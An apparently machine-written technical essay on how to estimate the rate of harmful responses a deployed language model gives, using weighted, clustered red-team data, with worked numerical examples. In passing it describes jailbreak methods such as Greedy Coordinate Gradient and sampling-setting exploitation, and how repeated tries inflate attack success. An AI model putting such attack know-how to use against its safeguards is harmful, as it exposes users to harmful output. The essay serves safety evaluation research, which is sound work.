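# Estimating deployment harm rates from clustered red-team data when users' inputs differ from the test set

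## The rate to be estimated, and the clusters in the data

Red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find inputs that make it misbehave. When the system is a language model, the attackers may be paid crowdworkers, outside experts or other language models, and an attack may be one prompt or a long conversation. A person or an automated judge then reads each response and gives it a harm label of 1 if it breaks a stated rule about harmful content and 0 if it does not. The share of attacks that result in a 1 is the attack success rate, which most published red-team results report first.

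The attack success rate matters little for finding faults, since one reproducible failure is enough to start work on a fix. But developers, regulators and customers also want to know how often a deployed model will give its users harmful responses. They need a harm rate, which is the share of model responses that a fixed scoring rule marks as harmful over a stated distribution of inputs. An attack success rate may be a harm rate, but only over inputs that attackers wrote because they expected them to work.

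OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) separates evaluations on challenging prompts from evaluations on representative ones. The challenging set consists of cases that existing models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that error rates on this set "are not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI gives a similar warning about the synthetic voice prompts it used to test GPT-Live, a speech model.

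The gap also appears in the wording of the prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts had a word-frequency similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how close the benchmarks are to genuine attacks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on a pass/fail proportion. They also combined failure rates with estimates of how common the relevant requests are in real use, and found that systems with similar benchmark scores could differ tenfold in implied deployment risk.

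### An invented data set

Suppose an evaluator hires 40 attackers. Each writes 20 prompts on a high-risk topic, A (say, weapons), and 5 on an ordinary sensitive topic, B (say, medication). The model answers each prompt once, and the evaluator applies the same scoring rule to all 1,000 responses.

| | Topic A | Topic B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per attacker | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Labelled responses | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
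| Harmful responses | 160 | 4 | 164 |
| Harm rate | 20% | 2% | 16.4% |
| Share of red-team prompts | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Expected share of deployment prompts | 2% | 98% | 100% |

The 16.4% rate is accurate for these 1,000 responses, but it is a poor guide to deployment, where 98% of prompts belong to the topic on which the model failed 4 times in 200.

Some symbols make the problem precise. Let X stand for an input, or for whatever the evaluator records about it (here, only the topic), and Y for the harm label. Write m(x) for the chance of harm given the input:

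m(x) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = x)

The test distribution, P, is the distribution of inputs in the red-team data. The target distribution, Q, is the distribution expected in deployment. The harm rate over each is an average of the same function m with different shares:

R(P) = Σ P(x) m(x) and R(Q) = Σ Q(x) m(x)

The raw rate estimates R(P), which comes to 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.164. The evaluator wants R(Q).

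Covariate shift is the assumption that P and Q differ while m stays the same. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Kaur gives the extreme case, where nothing links the two distributions. Even a test with no harmful responses then puts no upper limit on the deployment rate, because the harm may occur in a region of inputs that users send constantly but the test almost never includes.

How strong the covariate shift assumption is depends on what X records. If X is the full text of the prompt, the assumption is fairly mild, since the same model given the same text under the same settings should behave the same way. But then hardly any deployment prompt has an exact match in the test set. If X is only the topic, matches are easy to find, but the assumption requires users' prompts on each topic to be as dangerous, on average, as attackers' prompts on that topic. It would fail if attackers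 were more skilled than users or kept adjusting a prompt until it worked.

### Per response, per prompt, per conversation or per user

Before any weighting, the evaluator has to define the rate to be estimated. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared. They use the statistical distinction between an estimand, the quantity in the wider population that one wants to know, and an estimate, the number calculated from the data. Two rates can be meaningfully compared if their estimands can be, and if each rate is a valid measurement of its own estimand. Defining an estimand requires a criterion for success, a distribution over the harmful goals that attackers pursue, the conditions of the attack (such as the attacker's resources and information) and a rule for combining several tries at one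 goal into a single result.

To estimate a deployment rate from red-team data, the evaluator changes only the distribution of prompts and holds the criterion, the conditions and the aggregation fixed. If any of those three also changes, reweighting the prompts cannot correct for it.

Aggregation distorts results the most in the cases that Chouldechova and colleagues examine. An earlier study reported a success rate of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation, a jailbreaking method that varies the model's sampling settings, and 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a rival method that searches for a string of characters to append to the prompt. The study used one response per harmful prompt for GCG but 392 for Generation Exploitation, from which an automated scorer picked the most promising. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing harm on each try, the probability that it does so at least once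 in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98.

Chouldechova and colleagues then reran part of the experiment with different sampling settings. The one-response success rate stayed near 0.2 under almost all of them, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. At higher temperatures, more prompts had some small risk instead of practically none.

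The per-response rate depends only on the average of m, but the at-least-once rate also depends on how the risk is spread over prompts. For example, suppose that in one pair of prompts each has a 20% chance of harm, and in another pair one prompt has a 40% chance and the other has none. With one response per prompt, the expected harm rate is 20% for both pairs. With ten responses per prompt, the expected share of prompts with at least one harmful response is 89% for the first pair and 50% for the second. An evaluator who has only one of the two rates therefore cannot work out the other.

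Published results do not always include enough data to estimate the right rate. Kaur discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts, or 1.2% of prompts (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%). Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, which is a per-response rate between 0.24% and 1.2%. Kaur points out that users receive responses, so a claim about deployment depends on the per-response rate, which cannot be calculated exactly from the card.

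Conversations add another level of clustering. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had 324 crowdworkers hold conversations with several models. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At each turn the worker saw two candidate responses and picked the more harmful one, which gave the red team twice as many chances to catch bad behaviour. The researchers then scored every model response in the transcript for harmlessness and used the lowest score for the whole conversation. Both steps keep the worst of several responses, which is sensible in a search for faults but gives a higher rate of harm than a user who sees one response per turn would face.

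Rates per user differ again, and OpenAI's traffic gives an idea of how much. When the company published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it also estimated how common signs of psychosis or mania are among its users. heise online's *ChatGPT* reports the estimates as about 0.07% of weekly active users and 0.01% of messages. These are rates of distress, not of harmful responses, but the sevenfold gap between them comes purely from the unit.

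The relationship between the message rate and the user rate depends on how correlated harmful responses are within each user's messages. If a user sends 100 messages, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of drawing a harmful response, the chance of at least one is about 9.5%. If harmful responses are concentrated in a minority of users, fewer than 9.5% of users will receive one at the same rate per message.

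The per-response rate is the simplest target for a claim about deployment. In the invented data, it equals the per-prompt rate because the model answered each prompt once. An evaluator who cares about users or whole conversations has to define Y and describe Q at that level from the start. For conversations, Y could be "at least one harmful response in the conversation".

The definition of the rate must also specify whether it covers only the prompts in the test or the wider population they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, makes this distinction for benchmarks. NIST's summary, *New Report*, defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" as performance across the larger universe of similar questions. The intervals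 for generalized accuracy are wider because a different draw of questions would have given a different result. A deployment rate is a generalized rate, since users won't send the model exactly those 1,000 test prompts.

### What counts as harm

The scoring rule defines Y, so it also defines m and every rate built on m. Researchers often borrow the rule. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others adopted a definition from earlier work or left it to their automated evaluator.

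Wan and colleagues scored the same outputs with eight evaluators from the literature, including a search for refusal phrases, trained safety classifiers and language models with judging instructions. For 520 responses from Meta's Llama-3 under the GCG attack, the attack success rate was 1.9% according to the HarmBench classifier, 7.7% according to OpenAI's moderation tool and 5.0% according to a human annotator. Llama-2 was more vulnerable than Llama-3 by the classifier's labels and less vulnerable by the moderation tool's, while the human labels showed hardly any difference.

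Some of this variation reflects real disagreement about harm, such as whether an absurd fake news story could mislead anyone. Some of it is error. Of the 34 Llama-3 responses that the moderation tool flagged and the annotator did not, the phrase search identified 32 as refusals, mostly of requests to make bombs or weapons. Some of it also comes from the choice of cutoff. For one judge that scored responses from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

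Newer judges still disagree. *X-AgentRed* (2026), a study of attacks on personal AI agents, had two language models judge the same scenarios. For one target, GPT-5.6 Sol, their verdicts gave rates of 46.0% and 23.6%. The rate was 50.0% if either verdict sufficed and 19.6% if both had to agree. People disagree as well. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers rate the success of 1,000 attacks. The reviewers' agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports 82 attacks by 20 people, of which 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. The success rate is 63% if the ambiguous cases count as failures, 80% if they count as successes and 76% if the analyst drops them.

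An evaluator may accept one rule as the definition of harm and estimate the rate at which that rule fires. Kaur's results about benchmarks take this form: they hold for whatever rate a fixed rule produces. If the rule is only a stand-in for something else, such as an expert's reading of company policy, its errors enter the estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected attack success rate as

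expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of truly harmful responses that the judge flags, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. They use the formula to show that two equally safe systems can look different. With a true rate of 50% for each, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each, the measured rates can come out at 60% and 46% if the judge's mistakes run in different directions.

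False positives are the greater concern in deployment, because true harm is rare there. Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The expected measured rate is 0.09% + 0.999%, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times too high. On red-team data with a true rate of 20%, the same judge would give 18.8%, which is close enough that the error would be easy to miss. The judge's error rates may also vary with the topic, so validating it on red-team transcripts, most of them about topic A, gives only weak evidence about its mistakes on topic B. Labels for a sample of responses that resemble deployment would be better evidence.

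The rule should apply to responses, because a prompt that sounds risky may have an acceptable answer. Chouldechova and colleagues looked through 160 supposedly harmful prompts from one large study and found questions about how adult dating apps work and how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of ten prompts in the political activities category, they judged that only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if the model complied. An evaluator who counts every answer to such prompts as a harm is measuring how often the model answers, rather than how often its answers are harmful.

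### What the clusters are

A cluster is a group of results that share a source and may therefore be correlated. The intracluster correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two harm labels in the same cluster after allowing for their inputs. For results j and k from cluster i,

ρ = corr(Yij, Yik | Xij, Xik)

ρ is conditional on the inputs because m already accounts for the greater similarity between labels on the same topic. ρ therefore measures only the additional similarity that comes from a shared source, such as the effect of an attacker's skill.

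In the invented data, suppose ρ = 0.2 for any two responses to the same attacker. Then one success on topic A raises the chance that the same attacker succeeds on another A prompt from 20% to 36% (0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8). On topic B, one success raises the chance of another from 2% to nearly 22%. For example, a population in which about 9% of attackers are experts can have exactly this correlation for every pair of prompts. The experts succeed on 76% of A prompts and 22% of B prompts, while everyone else succeeds on 14% of A prompts and never on B. The averages are still 20% and 2%. Among 40 attackers we would expect about four experts, and all the harmful B responses would come from them. Another draw of 40 people could easily include two experts or six, and the B rate would change accordingly. So 200 labels from 40 people carry less information about topic B than 200 labels from 200 people.

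Real data sets are much less even. Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks, and about 50 of the 324 workers produced about 80% of them. When the researchers fitted a model with a separate term for each worker, they found that some workers were far more effective than others. The data also have several levels, with turns within conversations, conversations in sets of five, and sets within workers. Some workers used a template, such as "an insulting term for X that starts with a Y", and changed only X and Y, so dozens of attacks might repeat one idea. The public release includes an anonymous identifier for each worker, which later analysts need to group the results by worker.

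The skew can be even more extreme. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a site that hosts security challenges for language models. The median user made 18 attempts and the busiest made 37,698, almost 18% of the total. Success rates on the 30 challenges ranged from 0.03% to 28%, and one of the hardest drew 55,201 attempts. The overall success rate of 1.97% therefore depends heavily on which challenges persistent users spent their time on.

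Correlation can come from seed prompts as well as from attackers. Many automated tests generate paraphrases of seed prompts, and the seed is then the natural cluster. But *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) had a language model write 25 versions of harmful queries and found that rewriting could shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Within a seed, ρ depends on how this variation among paraphrases compares with the differences between seeds, and the evaluator has to estimate it.

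Repeated samples of a single prompt also form clusters. They are independent given the exact text of the prompt, but if X records only the topic, they share everything else particular to that prompt and their labels are correlated given X. This correlation, ρ, equals the variance of the harm probability across prompts divided by the total variance of a label. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which the probability of a correct answer varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the total variance is 1/4, so ρ is one third. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers as if they were separate questions. On real benchmarks with grouped questions, the standard errors that allowed for the groups were up to three times the naive ones.

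Clusters can also cross one another. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a study of whether models put higher-priority instructions first, recruited 127 red-teamers and had each attack ten combinations of a system and a task. Most combinations went to 17 people each. Two results can therefore share an attacker, a combination, or neither, so grouping by attacker alone does not produce independent groups. The red-teamers also refined their attacks over several attempts, and the study reports success per task separately from success per attempt. For adaptive attacks like these, Kaur goes further and treats a whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred probes, each based on the results of the last.

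Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the choice of clusters should follow from the study's design, meaning how units entered the sample or how the researcher assigned treatments. They consider it a mistake to compute the standard error under each of the many candidate groupings and keep the largest. If the researcher first drew some clusters from a larger population of clusters and then drew units within them, the standard error must reflect the clusters that were not sampled. If units entered one by one at random, and the researcher did not assign treatment to whole groups, the standard error needs no adjustment for clustering.

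They back this with a simulation. They created ten million units in 100 groups, set the treatment effect to +1 in half the groups and −1 in the other half, assigned treatment to individual units at random, and drew a 1% random sample of units. The clustered standard error was 0.100 and the ordinary one was 0.004. The ordinary one was right because the sample included every group, so there were no missing groups whose effects might have changed the answer. One could not have told this from the data alone, since the clustered standard error depends on the outcomes and not on how the sample was drawn.

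Estimating a single harm rate involves no treatment, so the rule depends only on sampling. Groups are clusters if the evaluator drew them from a larger supply and a repeat of the study would draw different ones. In the invented data, the 40 attackers are clusters because they stand for a larger pool and a repeat would hire other people. Topics A and B are not clusters, because together they cover all of deployment by construction and a repeat would use the same two. If the attackers had all worked from a common list of seed prompts drawn from many possible seeds, the seeds would be a second set of clusters, crossed with the attackers. The seeds would not be clusters if the list were the whole range of interest. Abadie and colleagues show that clustering by a coarser unit as a precaution can make standard errors needlessly large, even in big samples.

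Applying the rule requires records of who wrote each input and which seed it came from. Kaur looked at nine public documents from frontier developers and found that none reported the dependence structure of its results.

### Two jobs for weights

Weights serve two separate purposes here. Target weights correct the bias that arises because the red-team data contain too many A prompts and too few B prompts. Multiplying each result by its target weight, w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), makes the mixture match deployment. More data would not remove this bias, because the raw rate would still settle on 16.4% with four million attackers instead of 40.

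Correlation weights reduce variance. Suppose that one attacker contributes 100 results on a single topic, another contributes one, and the correlation between results from the same attacker, ρ, is 0.2. The 100 results are partly redundant because they all depend on one person's skill. If both attackers come from the same population and the number of attempts is unrelated to skill, the most precise average gives the first attacker about 4.8 times the weight of the second, whereas a plain average gives 100 times the weight. Both averages are unbiased under these conditions, so the choice affects only how far a typical estimate falls from the truth.

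That separation is complete only if the correlation weights don't change the mixture of inputs. If prolific attackers are also more skilled, giving them less weight changes the population that the estimate describes. If the weights treat A and B prompts differently, they change the balance between a 20% rate and a 2% rate, which the target weights were meant to set.

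## Weighting test prompts to match deployment

Target weights rest on one line of algebra. The deployment rate is an average of m(x) with the shares Q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by P(x) turns it into an average over the test distribution:

R(Q) = Σ Q(x) m(x) = Σ P(x) w(x) m(x) = E_P[w(X) Y], with w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)

E_P stands for the expected value when inputs come from P. The last step holds because labels with input x average m(x). An evaluator can therefore multiply each red-team label by its weight and take the mean. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, give the two conditions for this. One is the covariate shift assumption, and the other is that every input that can occur under Q must also be possible under P. (The same weights can go into fitting a regression model, where Shimodaira showed in 2000 that they help mainly when the model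 is wrong.)

Neither condition mentions independence. Write Xij and Yij for the input and label of result j in cluster i, and n for the number of results. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, however strongly the terms are correlated, so

E[(1/n) Σ w(Xij) Yij] = (1/n) Σ E[w(Xij) m(Xij)] = R(Q)

The bias correction requires only that each result's input has distribution P and that the chance of harm given that input is m. It doesn't depend on how results are correlated, so the correction for independent data also works unchanged for clustered data. Clustering does change the standard error, because the variance depends on correlations between pairs of results.

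"Taken alone" includes the random draw of the attacker. One person may write only A prompts and another only B prompts, and P is then the distribution that results from drawing a person and then a prompt. In the earlier example with experts, an expert's results, weighted to deployment, have an expected harm rate of about 23%, and everyone else's about 0.3%. Experts are 9% of the population, so the average is 2.36%, which is the correct rate. The estimate from a particular group of 40 attackers may still be far off. If two of them are experts, the expected estimate is 1.4%, and if six are, it is 3.7%.

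### Weights from topics

The simplest way to weight test prompts is to sort them into groups, or strata, and divide each group's share of deployment by its share of the test. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. In the invented data, the weight is 0.02/0.80 = 0.025 for topic A and 0.98/0.20 = 4.9 for topic B.

| | Topic A | Topic B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled responses | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
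| Target weight | 0.025 | 4.9 | |
| Sum of weights | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Harmful responses | 160 | 4 | 164 |
| Weighted harmful responses | 4.0 | 19.6 | 23.6 |

The weighted estimate is 23.6/1,000, or 2.36%, compared with a raw rate of 16.4%. The four harmful B responses account for 83% of it. One more harmful response would raise the estimate by 0.49 percentage points on topic B, but by only 0.0025 percentage points on topic A. A single false positive from the judge on topic B therefore raises the estimate as much as 196 on topic A.

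The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a quick measure of what unequal weights cost:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here the effective sample size is 1,000² / 4,802.5, or about 208, so the weighting multiplies the variance by about 4.8 before any allowance for clustering. Kish's formula assumes that all labels are equally variable, which is only roughly true here because labels on B, where harm is rare, vary less than labels on A. For independent labels and fixed topic counts, an exact calculation gives an effective sample size of about 245.

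Most of the loss comes from the test's design. The best split for estimating this one rate from 1,000 independent results would have been about 55 prompts on A and 945 on B. A red team that wants to find failures has good reason to choose nearly the reverse, with most prompts on A.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to a security audit covering 31,132 "skills", which are packages of instructions and sometimes code that AI agents load. The auditors oversampled skills with bundled scripts, which made up 40% of their sample but 11.5% of the population. A skill with scripts therefore got a weight of 0.29 and one without got 1.48. They also took equal numbers from two online collections that made up 64% and 36% of the population, so they multiplied each skill's weight by a second weight to correct for this. Weighting lowered the estimated share of vulnerable skills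 from 38.7% to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% that an automated scan of the full population found. Multiplying the two weights is exact only if scripts are equally common in the two collections, both in the population and in the sample. Otherwise, the auditors would need a separate weight for each combination of collection and script status.

With many characteristics, some combinations will have no test prompts. Calibration weighting avoids this problem by choosing weights that reproduce known totals, such as the share of each topic and each language, without matching every combination. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) uses it to reweight test errors for maps because density ratios estimated over many dimensions are often unstable. However, a harm concentrated in one combination, such as medication questions in Polish, can still be misweighted when the topic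 and language totals are both right.

### Samples of real traffic

The evaluator also has to know the deployment shares. In the invented data, if a share q of deployment prompts concerns topic A, the estimated rate is 0.02 + 0.18q, which is 2.2% when q is 1% and 3.8% when q is 10%. Errors in q change the estimate fairly little, but only because the two topic rates differ by just 18 points.

A developer's own logs are the closest source to deployment traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The sample excludes users who did not allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement, as well as Temporary Chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding product Codex and any conversation with a file attached. People asking about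 something embarrassing or illegal seem more likely than most to choose a Temporary Chat, so the missing traffic may well differ in risk from the sample.

An evaluator who has the full text of real conversations can also skip the weights and run the new model on those conversations, as Williams and colleagues did. Weighting is for evaluators who know only the shares of different kinds of traffic, or who already have labels on red-team prompts and cannot afford enough new labels.

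Outsiders have to rely on public collections of conversations. One is *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which contains a million conversations from 210,479 IP addresses, recorded between April and August 2023 on a free site where visitors could chat with 25 models or compare them side by side. Many visitors came to test the models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions in which adversarial and explicit prompts come early, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) finds more edge cases and ill-defined tasks in LMSYS-Chat-1M than in WildChat, another public collection. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 5% of the conversations. Zheng and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts, probably submitted by scripts, and warned that the topics may not match real-world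 use.

Q can also depend on the model. In their counts, the share of conversations with a flagged message from the user was 2.8% for Llama-2-13B-chat, which rarely complied with harmful requests, and 22.8% for Vicuna-33B, which usually did, on the same site. Users may have taken their riskier requests to the model that would answer them, or sent more of them once it had answered. Either way, a safer model may receive different prompts from the one it replaces, and logs from the old model would then give the wrong Q for the new one.

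*WildChat* (2024), from the research institute Ai2, collected its million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who consented to being recorded. The paper notes that the service ran on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and so attracted mostly developers and people in IT, and that anonymity may have encouraged conversations that users would avoid on a service with accounts. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a later release of 4.8 million conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat users resembled Copilot's most active users. By the end of the periods they studied, generating text made up 55.3% of tasks in WildChat and 11.6% in Copilot. Later WildChat data also contain bursts of templated requests, such as translation jobs, that appear to come from software calling an API. OpenAI researchers have nonetheless tested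 WildChat as a substitute for production traffic, with some success.

Other collections contain conversations that users chose to publish, and these are longer. *ShareChat* (2025) reports an average of 3.5 turns for ShareGPT, a set of shared ChatGPT conversations, compared with 2.0 for LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1.6 for WildChat. People presumably share conversations they found interesting or funny and rarely publish ones they are ashamed of.

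Deployment also changes. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, divided WildChat's English prompts into 12 periods, 8 user groups (defined by when users first appeared and how much they wrote) and 9 regions. They paired training prompts from one slice with test prompts from another, forming 192 pairs. They compared the slices using MAUVE, a similarity score for two bodies of text that is close to 1 when they match. They fine-tuned three base models on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with those of an "oracle" trained on the slice that supplied the test prompts.

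| Slices that differ by | Average MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Random samples of WildChat had a MAUVE score of 0.96 against one another, so all three kinds of shift are real. The study measured the quality of answers from small fine-tuned models, not harm rates. Still, its results suggest that the text alone is a poor guide to how dangerous a shift is. User groups had the most similar prompts by MAUVE, yet models lost about as often across groups as across regions, where the prompts had almost nothing in common. Some of the regional gap may also come from language, since one of the prompts shown for Paris is in French even though the study kept only English.

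Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 Copilot users and found that individual habits barely changed. Most of the change in the overall mix came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. Last year's logs will therefore probably be a poor guide to Q for a launch in a new country or to a new group of customers.

### Weights from the text of the prompts

Topics capture only part of the difference between two sets of prompts. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained classifiers to identify which of seven public collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. Even with telltale marks such as placeholders for redacted names removed, the classifiers were right 53% of the time, against 14% for guessing. Suh and Chang then compared pairs of collections, using subsets that matched on topic, the user's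 goal, how later turns followed from earlier ones, and length. Accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 points, to between 75% and 83%, where guessing would give 50%.

This looks bad for topic weights, but a difference in wording biases the estimate only if it is related to harm. Suppose an evaluator uses some approximate weight v(x) in place of the true w(x). The error in the expected estimate is

E_P[v(X) Y] − R(Q) = E_P[(v(X) − w(X)) m(X)]

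The weights need to correct only for differences between users' and attackers' prompts that affect the model's behaviour. For example, users may describe a symptom before asking about a drug, which matters if it makes the model more willing to give a dangerous dose. Users may also write in lower case when attackers don't, but the weights can ignore this if case has no effect on the model's behaviour. *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2026) derives a similar formula for an estimator that combines two data sources, then adjusts a rough density ratio until chosen features balance. For red-team data, the features to balance are the ones that predict harm, which the evaluator can look for in the labelled results.

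A classifier can also produce the weights. The evaluator pools the test prompts with a sample of deployment prompts and trains a model to estimate c(x), the probability that a prompt with features x came from deployment. By Bayes' rule,

w(x) = [c(x) / (1 − c(x))] × (number of test prompts / number of deployment prompts)

In the invented example, 1,000 prompts from each source would include 200 test prompts and 980 deployment prompts on topic B. A classifier using only the topic would give these prompts c = 980/1,180, so the odds, c/(1 − c), are again 4.9. With the full text, it can distinguish prompts much more finely.

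The probabilities have to be accurate, and a classifier can be very good at telling the two sources apart without meeting this requirement. With equal sample sizes, a prompt with c = 0.99 gets a weight of 99 and one with c = 0.999 gets 999, so a small error in c near 1 can change the weight about tenfold. *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) uses plain logistic regression for this step because noise in the ratio directly affects the final estimate. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) warns that a flexible estimator may fit random fluctuations that need no correction.

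Artefacts in the text can also distort the weights. When Suh and Chang put the redaction marks back, accuracy on a three-way task rose from 72.5% to 78.7%, and showing the assistant's replies raised it to 94.2%. A classifier that relies on redaction tags would assign extreme weights for a reason unrelated to harm. The evaluator should strip these marks from both samples, and should leave out the model's responses because w is a function of the input.

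Some evidence suggests that classifier scores also carry the topic information. When Suh and Chang matched ShareGPT with LMSYS-Chat-1M on classifier scores alone, the difference in what users were trying to do fell from 13.05 to 1.57 percentage points, compared with about 1.27 points between two random halves of a single collection.

It is also possible to estimate the ratio directly, without a classifier. The evaluator looks for the function v that minimises the expected squared error E_P[(v − w)²]. Expanding the square gives E_P[v²] − 2E_P[vw] plus a constant, and E_P[vw] is just E_Q[v]. The unknown w drops out, leaving a quantity that needs only the two samples of prompts:

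(average of v² over test prompts) − 2 × (average of v over deployment prompts)

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, use this criterion, known as a Riesz loss, on numerical summaries of text called embeddings. Their problem is slightly different, since their human raters also differ from the target population and may skip some items, but the weights do the same job. They caution that plain reweighting has high variance on text, and recommend combining it with a model of the outcome. In the notation used here, with m̂ for a model that predicts harm from the prompt and v for the estimated weight, the combined estimate is

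(average of m̂ over deployment prompts) + (average of v × (Y − m̂) over test results)

The estimator is "doubly robust" because it is right on average if either m̂ or v is right. If m̂ equals m, the second term averages zero whatever the weights are. If v equals w, the second term averages R(Q) − E_Q[m̂], which cancels the error in the first. Both arguments use only expectations, so they also hold for clustered data. But they require m̂ and v to come from data independent of the results they are applied to. Guerdan and colleagues do this by splitting the results into random folds and fitting on all but one, which works for independent data. With red-team data, each attacker's results must stay in the same fold. Otherwise, m̂ can learn how successful an attacker is from that attacker's other prompts.

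### Normalising and trimming

The average of w × Y over n results is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, named after two survey statisticians. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n gives the Hájek estimator:

Horvitz–Thompson: Σ wY / n

Hájek: Σ wY / Σ w

The Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek estimates agree in the invented data because the weights add up to 1,000. Suppose instead that attackers choose their own topics, with an 80% chance of A each time, and the sample contains 750 A prompts and 250 B prompts. With the same harm rates, there are 150 harmful responses on A and 5 on B. The weighted count is 28.25 and the weights add up to 1,243.75. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is 2.83% and the Hájek estimate is 2.27%, against a true rate of 2.36%. If every response had been harmful, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate would have been 124%.

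The Horvitz–Thompson estimator is unbiased when the weights are known. The Hájek estimator has a small bias because it is a ratio of two random quantities. This bias shrinks as the number of independent clusters grows, but adding prompts from the same attackers won't remove it. Hájek is still the better default here because its estimate can't exceed 100%, it usually varies less, and it needs the weights only up to a constant factor, which helps when a classifier produced them. Post-stratification normalises within each topic rather than across the whole sample, and in this sample it recovers 2.36% exactly.

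Normalising does little to reduce the influence of a few huge weights. Suppose 999 prompts each have weight 0.9 and one has weight 100. Kish's effective sample size is only 92, because that one prompt represents a tenth of deployment. Trimming, also called clipping, lowers any weight above a cap to the cap. With a cap of 10, the effective sample size rises to 909.

But trimming biases the estimate. In that example, it cuts the prompt's region from 10% of the weighted sample to 1.1%. If the harm rate is 10% in that region and 1% elsewhere, the true overall rate is 1.9%, but the expected trimmed estimate is 1.1%. More data will not remove this bias if the cap stays the same.

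A gentler method, which Zhang and colleagues study, raises every weight to a power between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). They average over several powers to improve predictions from a regression, where a correctly specified model has the same coefficients whatever the power. A harm rate can change with the power, because any power below 1 changes the mixture of prompts that the estimate describes. The normalised estimates for the original invented data follow.

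| Weights | Share given to topic A | Estimate | Kish's effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 16.4% | 1,000 |
| Square root of target weights | 22% | 6.0% | 324 |
| Target weights capped at 2 | 4.8% | 2.86% | 220 |
| Full target weights | 2% | 2.36% | 208 |

The cap of 2 adds half a percentage point of bias and barely increases the effective sample size. Trimming works when a few prompts have extreme weights, but here 200 prompts share the same large weight and represent nearly all of deployment.

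The direction of the bias from trimming depends on whether the weights are normalised. Without normalisation, trimming can only lower the estimate, because it removes weight from some harmful responses and adds none to others. The cap of 2 would then give 1.2%. With normalisation, trimming effectively shifts weight from B back to A, which moves the estimate up towards the raw rate. An evaluator who trims should fix the cap before seeing the harm labels and report the estimate at several caps.

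### Inputs that the test lacks

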